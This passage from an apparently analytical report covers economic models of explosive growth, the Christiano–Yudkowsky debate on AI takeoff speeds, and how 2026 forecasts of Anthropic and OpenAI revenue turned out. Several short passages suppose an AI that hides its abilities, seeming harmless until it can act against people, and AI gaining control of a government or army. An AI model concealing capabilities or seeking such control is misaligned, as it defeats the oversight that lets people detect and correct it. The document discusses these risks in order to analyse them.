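On this reading, a forecaster should look for a small part of the economy that is already growing at the new rate. AI revenue is an obvious candidate. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue run rate is about 0.12 percent of world output, so tripling it in a year would add at most a quarter of a percentage point to world growth. But Hanson also notes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Fast AI revenue growth in a slow-growing world economy is therefore consistent with both the start of a new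 era and an ordinary new industry.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 report defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, enough to double it in about 2.6 years. The report attributes the long acceleration in growth to a feedback loop, and the steady growth since 1900 to the end of that loop. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Then families became smaller as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people. Since then, growth has stayed steady because a growing number of researchers has roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

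AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. If AI systems can do the work of people, including research, more output can pay for more AI systems, which produce more ideas. Davidson adds that many standard growth models also produce explosive growth if capital can replace labour. Even someone who distrusts all these models should be cautious about using 120 years of steady growth to rule out another acceleration.

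Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth slows.

Economists in a survey that Davidson cites were much more sceptical. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. They had seen growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, and nobody had asked them about AI, so the survey mostly shows what they expected if the economy continued as before.

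### Guessed figures and a missing acceleration

Nobody measured world output in the distant past, so for most dates before 1500 Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. The income estimates start at an assumed $400 a year and move in step with population between a few fixed dates, so the output series for that period contains little information beyond the population figures. The population figures are uncertain by about 25 percent in 1700, 75 percent in the year 1 and 100 percent in 10,000 BC, according to a database that Roodman used.

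Moving all the early output figures up or down by these margins changed the date of infinity only to 2043 or 2050. This suggests that errors affecting the whole series in one direction matter little, but the test wouldn't reveal a spurt of growth that the estimates wrongly leave out or include. Kremer argues, more convincingly, that early growth must have been tiny whatever the exact figures were. That shows that growth has sped up, but not whether it did so continuously.

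Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the effects of AI, tested the continuous version in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* and rejected its claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. Alternatives include Hanson's exponential eras and a series of S-curves, each with a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. Garfinkel prefers a messier account, in which growth in each era followed no clear pattern below some rough upper limit.

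Kremer's table partly supports this challenge. World population grew about 0.12 percent a year from 1000 BC to the year 1, 0.04 percent in the next thousand years and 0.12 percent from 1000 to 1700. The population rose from 50 million to 610 million over the whole period, so on Kremer's line the growth rate should have risen about twelvefold. Most of the acceleration in the table comes early in the farming era or after 1700.

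In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman pointed out that strict proportionality means b = 1, whereas any b above zero leads to infinity. Roodman estimated b at only 0.55. But Roodman also accepted that growth may have risen in separate episodes, possibly all of them in the past. An episodic history doesn't rule out another episode, as Hanson's forecast shows, but it removes the reason to expect one by a particular date.

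Davidson's broken loop explains the slower growth since the 1960s better than either curve does, but anyone who accepts that explanation has to give up simple extrapolation. If growth stopped accelerating because more output no longer led to more people, it will accelerate again only if something else can fill the role of a growing population. Ancient population figures contain no evidence about whether AI can do that.

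### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

AI may automate most work and still leave some tasks that limit total output. Suppose that AI makes the tasks behind 90 percent of production costs free, and that the economy needs the remaining tasks in fixed proportion to output. Even if all the freed resources move to those remaining tasks, output can rise at most tenfold. If the automation takes ten years, a tenfold rise means growth of 26 percent a year. If it takes thirty, growth is only 8 percent a year. Bottlenecks therefore limit how long fast growth can last, but they don't necessarily prevent it.

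Diminishing returns are a separate problem. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that forecasts like Davidson's depend on a "knife edge". If AI replaces all labour, output depends on technology A and capital K, where capital includes the AI systems:

Y = AK^α

When α is below 1, each additional machine adds less than the one before. Growth from investment then slows until it settles at

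growth rate of A / (1 − α)

Growth depends heavily on how far α is below 1. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, an α of 0.35, a common figure for today's economies, gives annual growth of about 1.5 percent per person. An α of 0.9 gives 10 percent, and 0.97 gives 33 percent. The knife-edge case matters for infinite output, but growth can be several times faster than today's without it.

For growth to keep accelerating, technology must improve at an increasing rate. AI would have to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Rising AI revenue pays for more chips and better models, but this feedback loop is not enough unless each round of investment raises the growth rate. With diminishing returns, the loop can continue for years while growth slows.

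In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, partly because quickly automating many tasks would raise output sharply even if some tasks were not automated. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

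### A trillion dollars against world output

The long record of economic growth gives good reason not to rule out faster growth just because the last century was steady. It is nearly useless for predicting when an AI company will reach a trillion-dollar milestone, because a company can do so without unusual growth in the world economy. Anthropic's valuation passed a trillion dollars while the world economy was growing at an ordinary rate, and a trillion dollars of yearly revenue is only about 0.9 percent of world output.

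Even a real change in world growth would hardly affect when an AI developer's revenue reaches a trillion dollars. If growth doubled from 3 to 6 percent a year for five years, world output would end up 15 percent higher than otherwise. If that raised the developer's revenue by 15 percent, and the revenue was growing 25 percent a quarter, it would reach a trillion dollars about two months earlier.

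## Whether AI's economic value must rise smoothly before transformative AI

A revenue forecast can help predict when transformative AI will arrive only if AI has to become very valuable before it transforms the economy. Gradualists think it does. Rising revenue would then be an early warning, and people would have years of visible change to prepare. If gradualists are wrong, the AI industry could look like any other fast-growing industry until shortly before the transformation.

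Much of this debate comes from two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano set out the gradualist argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, answered the essay section by section in 2021, and the two then argued about it in a series of written conversations.

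### Christiano's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI system, someone can build a slightly weaker one.
2. The slightly weaker system is already worth a great deal, because it can do much of the same work.
3. Many well-funded groups are competing to make AI more useful, so one of them will build and sell the weaker system once it is possible.
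4. AI's value therefore rises through the intermediate levels, without a large jump just before transformative AI.

Christiano's essay illustrates this with a hypothetical investment. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could have raised half as much, trained a weaker AI that could still transform the world, and made enormous profits for six months.

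People call this view "slow takeoff", which is confusing because the view implies that AI has a large effect sooner. Growth is slow only in comparison with a sudden jump.

In a later conversation (Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, 2021), Christiano gave two reasons to expect few jumps. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, so a small group with one clever idea rarely gets far ahead. Large expected returns also attract many people, who find the intermediate steps. He considered the first a strong regularity in the history of technology and the second a slightly weaker one, and thought that either could be enough. According to Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

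### The output-doubling test

Christiano turned the argument into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now.

Two hypothetical growth paths show how the test works. In the first, output grows by 8, 15, 25 and 45 percent in successive years, then by 100 percent. This path passes because output reaches 2.25 times its starting level over the four years before the year in which it doubles. In the second, output grows by 3, 4, 5 and 6 percent, then by 100 percent. This path fails because output rises by only 19 percent over the same four years.

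AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The most likely cases are in the early farming period, including the years between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. That supports Christiano a little, but the output figures for those millennia are mostly guesses. In 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave his prediction a 69 percent chance, about 4 points lower than before the debate.

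The prediction comes true as soon as output doubles over four years, provided it hasn't already doubled within a single year. It can fail only when a one-year doubling comes first, which is too late for a warning. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect a one-year doubling in any ordinary sense. In his main scenario, growth stays around 5 percent until everyone suddenly dies. He would accept the test only if machines consuming the solar system within days counted as a doubling of output.

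### Thresholds, regulation and hidden abilities

Yudkowsky mostly accepts that weaker systems come first, but says that "first" may mean only hours earlier. He mainly disputes that these systems are already worth a great deal, because a system with 95 percent of the necessary technology can have far less than 10 percent of the impact. For instance, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Better technology has to produce better abilities, which have to affect the world, and there can be a threshold at either step.

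Regulation and slow adoption could also keep AI's early economic value small. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the road, and restrictions that stop people from building houses can stop robots too. A system powerful enough to take over the world wouldn't wait for approval, so its effects could arrive all at once.

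An AI could even hide what it can do. If it wanted to act against people but expected them to notice, it would do better to seem harmless until it was nearly certain of succeeding. Its economic value would then understate its ability, and the gap would be widest when people most needed to know about it.

The regulatory objection is strong for medicine, transport and construction. But Christiano's argument requires only that AI developers can freely enter some large markets, and programming has turned out to be one.

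### Self-improvement and the crossover point

Yudkowsky's other main reply is that AI can improve AI, and this feedback loop can turn a small difference in ability into a huge difference in results. He compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, and grows by about the same factor if each is 1.001 times the size of the last.

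Alexander doubts the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction because AI research doesn't lose discoveries the way a chain reaction loses neutrons. On this view, an AI that can keep improving itself will eventually make substantial progress, and the disagreement is about how long that takes.

A simple model helps with this. Let q be the quality of AI systems. Human researchers raise it by h a year, and AI systems add an amount proportional to their own quality:

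dq/dt = h + rq

If q starts at 0, the speed of progress after t years is he^(rt). AI contributes as much as humans do after ln 2 / r years, when total progress is twice as fast as at the start. With r = 0.1, this takes 6.9 years, and the speed rises smoothly throughout.

Now suppose that r is zero until the last necessary component is in place, like an engine that doesn't turn until it has all its pistons. If r jumps from 0 to 10 after seven years, progress immediately becomes 71 times as fast. Much of the disagreement is about which assumption about r is more realistic.

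Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, because a much faster AI would have overtaken them earlier. Progress would still speed up a lot after that. He suggested that once AI has doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. This hyperbolic growth can be very fast without a jump.

Alexander finds Christiano more convincing here. Programming assistants already do some of the work of AI research, much as interns do in a professor's laboratory. Yudkowsky's view requires a long period in which better AI adds almost nothing to research, followed by a system that can do all of it. Alexander sees no particular evidence for such a gap.

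### The Wright Flyer and nuclear weapons

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 is a test case for whether early versions of a technology are already valuable. Yudkowsky points out that earlier machines did not fly at all, even at a fifth of its speed. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra explains that this doesn't trouble Christiano because hardly anyone was trying to increase how high machines could fly, so that height could jump. Many people cared about the cost of travelling a mile, and aircraft changed that only after decades of investment.

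The case therefore shows a jump in ability without a jump in economic value. Its implications for AI depend on which AI system corresponds to the Wright Flyer, and the history of aviation can't settle that. Cotra suggests AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that helped start the deep-learning boom, which would mean that AI is now going through the long period of investment that follows the first flight. Yudkowsky thinks the first flight will be the first AI with truly general intelligence, which may owe little to the AI business that came before it.

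Nuclear weapons are a much better counterexample to the premise that slightly weaker versions come first. The Hiroshima bomb released about 3,400 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT, while the best conventional explosives release less than twice as much. Nobody had a working nuclear bomb a tenth as powerful a year earlier. Shortly before the first reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was nearly able to, but it produced no useful power at that stage.

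Christiano kept asking for other technologies with a comparable jump. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher in the same discussion, treated the atomic bomb as a rare case. If 1 technology in 20 jumps like this, a forecaster might start with a 5 percent chance for a new one and raise it on learning that the technology uses entirely new physics. Shah saw no such reason to raise it for AI. Rob Bensinger, who was closer to Yudkowsky's view, replied that human intelligence is the reason, since it has already let humans take over the world.

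### AlphaGo and chimpanzees

AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, is a test case for whether competition fills in the intermediate steps. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that, at the current rate of improvement, Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. The win was less of a surprise by then, because AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion and forecasters gave it about a 65 percent chance of beating Lee.

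Christiano attributes the jump in computer Go to how little people had spent on it before DeepMind assigned a large team. He expects the jump to look much smaller on a plot of playing strength against spending as well as time. AI now attracts enormous investment, so there should be fewer neglected areas where one company can leap ahead. This seems right for products that many companies sell, but less certain for methods that only a few researchers take seriously. Go programs also earn almost nothing, so this case is weak evidence about revenue.

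Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. This is the most serious challenge to the premise that a slightly weaker system is worth nearly as much as a stronger one. The two species separated about seven million years ago. Alexander compares that period with 500 million years of animal evolution and calculates that the same proportion of the history of AI research since 1955 would be about one year.

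Christiano replies that evolution didn't select animals for skill at science or technology, so an easy improvement in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI developers look for useful abilities directly, so they would probably find such an improvement much earlier, while their systems were still weak.

Yudkowsky answers that the example still shows what is possible. A modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear reactors, although its ancestors had only needed to make stone tools and outwit each other. AI researchers could find a similar change. Alexander eventually agreed with Christiano that the analogy shouldn't count for much, which seems right, because evolution and a competitive industry select for such different things. But the example does mean we can't assume that weaker systems are worth nearly as much as stronger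 ones for intelligence in general.

### AI Impacts' study of discontinuities

AI Impacts tried to count sudden jumps in technological progress rather than rely on examples like these. Its results, published in 2020, covered nearly 40 trends, such as the length of bridges, the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span about 500 metres longer than the previous record. If the record had been rising by 5 metres a year, that increase would equal 100 years of progress.

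The study found ten events that each clearly advanced a technological trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. They included nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. About a third of the trends studied contained at least one such event.

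A third is far too high as a base rate, because AI Impacts had looked for trends in which it or other people suspected a jump. If it picked the 40 most suspicious of 400 comparable trends, and the only large jumps were 12 among those 40, the true rate would be 3 percent. People may also notice a measure only because something made it jump. But the study would miss jumps in things nobody recorded.

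The study suggests that large jumps happen but are uncommon, and that most matter little. A bridge with a record span, for example, helps people cross a river but doesn't transform the economy. The study's list of jumps is therefore better evidence against a universal rule of smooth technical progress than against Christiano's claim about economic value.

Yudkowsky denies that bridges have anything to do with AI. Bensinger adds that how often other inventions change the world hardly matters once we know that this one is a new kind of intelligence. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, the researcher Carl Shulman made the best case for using that frequency anyway. He argued that thousands of inventions, including those in computer science, show that useful ideas usually come in many small pieces, and that a huge leap from one new algorithm, just as AI begins to speed up its own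 development, would be a separate unlikely event.

Measuring jumps in years also sets a very high bar for anything that grows as fast as AI revenue. If revenue triples every year, a jump worth ten years of growth multiplies it by 59,000. Starting from the roughly $131 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking in by autumn 2026, such a jump would bring revenue to about 70 times current world output. AI could transform the economy within a few years without a jump that large.

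### Kokotajlo on output as a measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in a 2020 essay that world output is a poor measure of how close transformative AI is. People who worry about AI care most about when they lose the ability to influence how it turns out. Kokotajlo thinks this could happen well before or well after economic growth speeds up, but more likely before.

A developer could use its best systems only for its own research, and those systems might become extremely capable while the company sold nothing new. An AI could also gain control of a government or an army without first making the economy grow. Neither would show up in world output, which would also be slow to reflect many other things people want to know about a takeoff, such as how many groups have similar systems.

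Output figures can also be nearly the same for very different changes in technology. Suppose AI makes the goods that account for half the cost of a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves other prices unchanged. The basket now costs 55 percent of what it did, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If those goods instead become 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys 2.0 times as much.

Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70 percent in the everyday sense of the term, but at about 85 percent under the output-doubling test. His argument is strong against waiting for output to double, but weaker against watching AI revenue, which would rise much earlier. But revenue also leaves out systems that a company keeps to itself, so Christiano has suggested tracking the cost of AI as well.

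### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff by what AI can do rather than by what it adds to economic output. Takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could do all of them.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If software in 2025 gets ten times as much out of each calculation as software did in 2020, then one calculation in 2025 counts as ten. The time that takeoff lasts is roughly

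takeoff time = capabilities distance / average speed

The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all tasks than one that can do 20 percent of them. The speed comes from a simulated economy in which companies spend more on training while research improves both chips and software.

Suppose takeoff requires a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which grows eightfold a year. Takeoff then lasts ln 10,000 / ln 8, or 4.4 years. If AI speeds up research enough that the second hundredfold increase takes half as long as the first, takeoff lasts 3.3 years. Davidson's own estimate was about three years, with clearly superhuman AI less than a year later, according to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which you wouldn't survive even though the slope is continuous.

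Economic output might give little warning of transformative AI, because adoption can lag behind ability. Suppose the share of tasks AI can do rises smoothly from 20 to 100 percent in three years, but firms need five years to adopt it for a given task. When AI can first do every task, firms would be using it only for the tasks it could do five years earlier, which are less than 20 percent of the total, so output would hardly have changed.

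Davidson's model can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky because it assumes that developers reach full automation by improving and scaling up today's methods. Yudkowsky has in mind a new method that makes most of that work unnecessary, and the model leaves out this possibility.

### Christiano's revenue test

Yudkowsky complained that smooth trends in technical measures don't show when AI will become useful or dangerous. Language models' scores on a standard test may improve steadily for years, with the models becoming useful only near the end of that period. Christiano answered that he was equally willing to predict revenue or the number of jobs that AI does.

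In 2023 Christiano proposed a revenue test that people could apply long before world output doubled. On the gradualist view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the opposing view they will earn less, but nobody had said how much less. Christiano spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million a year, which a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion, so each of the six factors of ten gets a sixth of the probability.

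Whenever revenue passes a level without a sudden takeoff, the versions with a takeoff below that level are wrong. If the share of the range ruled out is s, the odds in favour of gradualism rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Christiano guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. Revenue at that level rules out two of the six factors of ten and multiplies the odds by 1.5. He also thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, or sooner. At $100 billion, the odds would be three times their starting value.

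His revenue forecast was good, if a little low. OpenAI passed $1 billion in 2023 and expected $13 billion for 2025, when Anthropic earned another $4.6 billion. Their combined annualized revenue reached about $100 billion in August 2026.

At $131 billion a year, the test favours gradualism by a factor of 3.2. That would raise the probability someone gives gradualism from 50 percent to 76 percent, or from 10 percent to 26 percent. Using the roughly $90 billion that the two companies are likely to book for 2026 instead lowers the factor only to 2.9.

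Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Christiano had made up the prediction he attributed to the other side. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff from a different kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and he doesn't think this implies anything about how much revenue language models will generate in the meantime. He also pointed out that translation alone is a business of about $60 billion a year, and that computers had been doing some of it since the 1990s. AI revenue was therefore always likely to pass $1 billion, so passing that level shouldn't count as strong evidence.

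Christiano replied that anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must still expect the impact of earlier AI to stay below some level, and should say which. The result depends heavily on the answer:

| Revenue at which a sudden takeoff might come | Share ruled out at $131 billion | Factor in favour of gradualism |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 69% | 3.2 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 59% | 2.4 |
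| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 53% | 2.1 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | None | 1.0 |

Byrnes's point about translation justifies dropping the lowest levels, which leaves a factor of about 2. That is evidence, but not enough to override other strong reasons to expect a jump. Putting the whole range above $1 trillion avoids any update, but requires explaining why AI can earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but not tens of trillions, without transforming the economy.

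### Other predictions from 2021

Christiano also expected programming assistants to start out poor and improve gradually until they made programming much faster. Their later history fits this well, and programming has become one of the main sources of AI revenue. He predicted huge speculative rises in the valuations of AI companies, and Anthropic's listing at more than a trillion dollars is one example.

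Yudkowsky predicted that world growth would stay on its usual path, and so far it has. He also allowed that early AI products might make money, so current AI revenue doesn't contradict his scenario outright, though it does count against any version in which regulation keeps the whole industry small.

Yudkowsky, however, did better in his best-known bet with Christiano, which was about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16 percent, and Christiano gave it 8 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about 2. Alexander had said that this outcome should shift people slightly towards Yudkowsky's view, but admitted that he hadn't followed the discussion of how the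 bet bears on the wider debate.

### Why a jump could still come

AI revenue so far is inconsistent with some versions of the view that transformative AI will arrive suddenly. Under the remaining versions, revenue would look almost the same as under gradualism until very late. In Alexander's summary, Christiano expects steady growth, and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until we suddenly die. Another year of strong revenue growth at Anthropic would therefore be consistent with both views.

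Revenue can also look smooth when AI ability jumps. Suppose a new model doubles what customers are willing to spend, but each month they close only a fifth of the remaining gap between their current spending and that new level, because they must approve budgets and change software. Revenue rises 49 percent in the first three months and 74 percent in six. The three-month increase is close to the 47 percent growth that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, so we can't tell from such figures whether growth came from one large improvement or several small ones.

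The two companies' combined revenue would have to double nearly ten more times to match world output. The trend has held from $1 billion to $131 billion, or about seven doublings. That gives gradualists some support, but their view requires the trend to continue over an even wider range.

If transformative AI comes soon, world output could fail the output-doubling test even if AI revenue grows perfectly smoothly. Suppose combined revenue triples every year for three years and AI then becomes able to do all human work. Revenue would have reached $3.5 trillion, or about 3 percent of today's world output. That is far too little to have doubled output in the preceding years, unless customers benefited by many times what they paid. Christiano would have been right that revenue rises smoothly, but wrong about output and about how much AI earns before growth becomes explosive.

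A trillion dollars of yearly revenue for the industry would be more informative than the growth so far. Using Christiano's original range, it would raise the factor in favour of gradualism from 3.2 to 6. In 2021 Christiano described a world with trillions of dollars invested in AI research and probably trillions in revenue, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. If the industry reaches that point while the world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate, Yudkowsky's prediction will have been wrong.

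## How forecasts of AI revenue and valuation have turned out

Forecasters and AI companies made many predictions about revenue in 2025 and 2026, and most are now close enough to their deadlines to compare with results. Some comparisons are provisional because the latest figures come from early December 2026.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored fairly only if it includes the date it was made, the quantity predicted and how to count it, a median, an interval and the date for checking it. For amounts of money, the usual measure of error is ln(outcome / median), which counts a forecast of half the true figure as equally wrong as a forecast of double. For dates, the error in months is enough.

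An interval needs its own score, because anyone can be right by making it very wide. A common one is

width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

where α is the chance that the interval leaves out, or 0.1 for a 90 percent interval. Lower is better. An interval of 14 months that contains the outcome scores 14. An interval of 4 months that misses by 3 months scores 4 + 20 × 3 = 64.

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

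A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose one person's 90 percent intervals contain the outcome 90 percent of the time, and another's contain it only half the time. A hit is 1.8 times as likely from the first person, and a miss is 5 times as likely from the second. Ten hits would be more than 350 times as likely from the first person, but only if the forecasts were independent.

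Forecasts of AI revenue are far from independent. Nearly all of them are about OpenAI and Anthropic, so one surge in demand for programming agents makes most of them too low together. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, the forecasts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.4.

### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

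In early 2026, Epoch AI fitted revenue trends for the two companies and extended them into the future. The projected trends crossed in August 2026, at about $43 billion of annualized revenue, with a 90 percent interval for the date running from February 2026 to April 2027.

Anthropic passed OpenAI much earlier. It announced a run rate of $14 billion on 12 February and more than $30 billion on 6 April (Willison 2026). OpenAI's run rate was $24 billion around the end of March, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion*. If Anthropic grew steadily between its two announcements, it passed OpenAI around 20 March at roughly $24 billion.

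The date depends somewhat on the counting rule:

| Rule | Crossover |
|---|---|
| Run rates as each company reports them | About 20 March 2026 |
| Anthropic's run rate reduced by a sixth for partner fees | Early April |
| OpenAI's run rate raised to include partner sales | By late May |
| Quarterly revenue | Second quarter of 2026 |

The date when Anthropic passed OpenAI is least certain when partner sales are counted, because estimates of OpenAI's partner sales vary. In April they could have added as much as $8 billion, enough to keep OpenAI slightly ahead. By May, Anthropic was at nearly $45 billion and OpenAI at roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. That gap was too large for partner sales to close. Quarterly revenue is easier to compare. OpenAI took in about $1 billion more than Anthropic in the first quarter and almost $5 billion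 less in the second.

Epoch AI was forecasting reported run rates, so its forecast should be judged against 20 March. Its median date was nearly five months too late, and its revenue figure was 1.8 times too high. On 20 March, its trend lines were at about $17 billion for Anthropic and $26 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's reported run rate was about 40 percent above its line and OpenAI's was about 9 percent below, so most of the error came from Anthropic growing faster than its trend.

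The outcome fell within the interval, but this was an easy test. Epoch AI published the forecast near the start of the interval, while OpenAI was still ahead, so only a crossover after April 2027 could have fallen outside it. Epoch AI also said the interval covered only statistical noise in the data.

Epoch AI's alternative forecast did worse. It used Anthropic's slower growth since July 2025 and predicted that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's in December 2026, about nine months too late. The slowdown was real, and a statistical test supported including it by 7 to 1, but it didn't last. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expected Anthropic to grow only 3× to 5× during 2026 and thought it would be lucky to match OpenAI by December.

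Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports a run rate of over $65 billion at the end of July. That put Anthropic two-thirds above Epoch AI's forecast. Growth then slowed, and by the end of October the company was only 16 percent above it. The forecast would therefore have looked poor in July and quite good three months later.

### Anthropic's plans for 2026

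Anthropic's forecasts for a full year ahead were no better than a curve through press reports, even though a company knows its own orders, prices and release dates. In late 2025 it was aiming for a run rate of $20 to $26 billion in 2026, or 2.2 to 2.9 times its level at the end of 2025, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028'de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*, which relays Reuters. The run rate grew 3.3-fold in the first 14 weeks of 2026, and by the end of October it was more than three times the top of the target range.

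Its forecasts were much more accurate over short periods. On 20 May, with more than half of the second quarter over, it expected $10.9 billion of revenue for the quarter (The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*), and the result was 6 percent higher. Around the beginning of June, it told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July (The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*), and it beat that figure by about 30 percent. It probably chose a figure it was confident of beating.

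Anthropic has also raised its long-range forecasts. In late 2025 its revenue goal for 2028 was $70 billion, and by October 2026 it was $190 to $200 billion. The 2028 outcome is not yet known, but a forecast that almost tripled within a year was very uncertain when it was made.

Underestimating demand left Anthropic with too little computing power by the summer, and it rationed access to Claude, according to West Virginia University's *From the AI Frontier* (2026). Demand in those months could therefore have been higher than its revenue indicated.

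### Weak months and a one-month surge

In mid-October, Anthropic told investors that third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion, slightly below the final figure. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) used this total to estimate revenue for each month and concluded that it had barely grown between July and September. Later figures support his conclusion. A $65 billion run rate at the end of July implies about $5.5 billion of revenue for that month, so August and September would have averaged an annual rate of about $68 billion.

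Investors lowered their forecasts of Anthropic's year-end revenue run rate to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. But the run rate had already reached $81 billion by the end of October, two months before the forecast date. In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, Ehsan (2026) calls this a startling one-month surge. Blodget was right about the past quarter, but two slow months did not predict the next quarter's growth.

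Analysts who had met Anthropic's management that same week expected $110 billion by the end of the year, according to Globes' *שווי מתחת ל־1.5 טריליון דולר*, citing Reuters. Reaching that from $81 billion would take 36 percent growth in two months. The two groups' forecasts for a date eleven weeks away differed by a factor of 1.5.

### OpenAI's missed target

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, after two months without growth, and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook. That outlook seems to have been a step towards the $70 billion OpenAI hoped to reach by the end of December, because growing towards that goal at a constant monthly rate from the end of September would have brought the run rate to $62.6 billion by the end of November. OpenAI would have to grow 40 percent in December to reach $70 billion on time.

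But OpenAI is ahead of the plan it made at the start of the year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2× in 2026. That would take its run rate from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $44 billion, or its annual revenue from $13 billion in 2025 to $29 billion, and OpenAI now expects $35 billion. The target it missed was one it had raised after a very good quarter.

The quarter was good partly because OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September, so anyone who extended the trend from the end of that month was starting from a peak in growth. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2, had a poor reception, and people familiar with the company blamed it for much of the shortfall. If revenue jumps with each release, a smooth curve fitted just after a jump will give forecasts that are too high.

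Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also cites competition from other developers as a cause. Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo were well received, but they explain very little of the missing revenue because Neon came out in late November and Ergo in December, after most or all of the two flat months. Anthropic's progress with business customers is a more plausible cause because it continued throughout the period.

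OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it failed to meet safety standards (Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*). The accounts of the missed target don't mention the cancellation, but it may have reduced sales.

Revenue curves could not have shown that GPT-6.1 would be cancelled, how GPT-6.2 would be received, or that Anthropic would limit distillation, in which other companies train their own models on Claude's answers. Globes reports that customers doing this brought in 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which the company expected to fall. Hindustan Times reports that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft were also pushing their staff towards internally developed tools.

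A forecast can allow for such events only by including an error band. When a target has none, as with OpenAI's $70 billion, investors have to guess how large a miss would be normal.

### Surveys and markets

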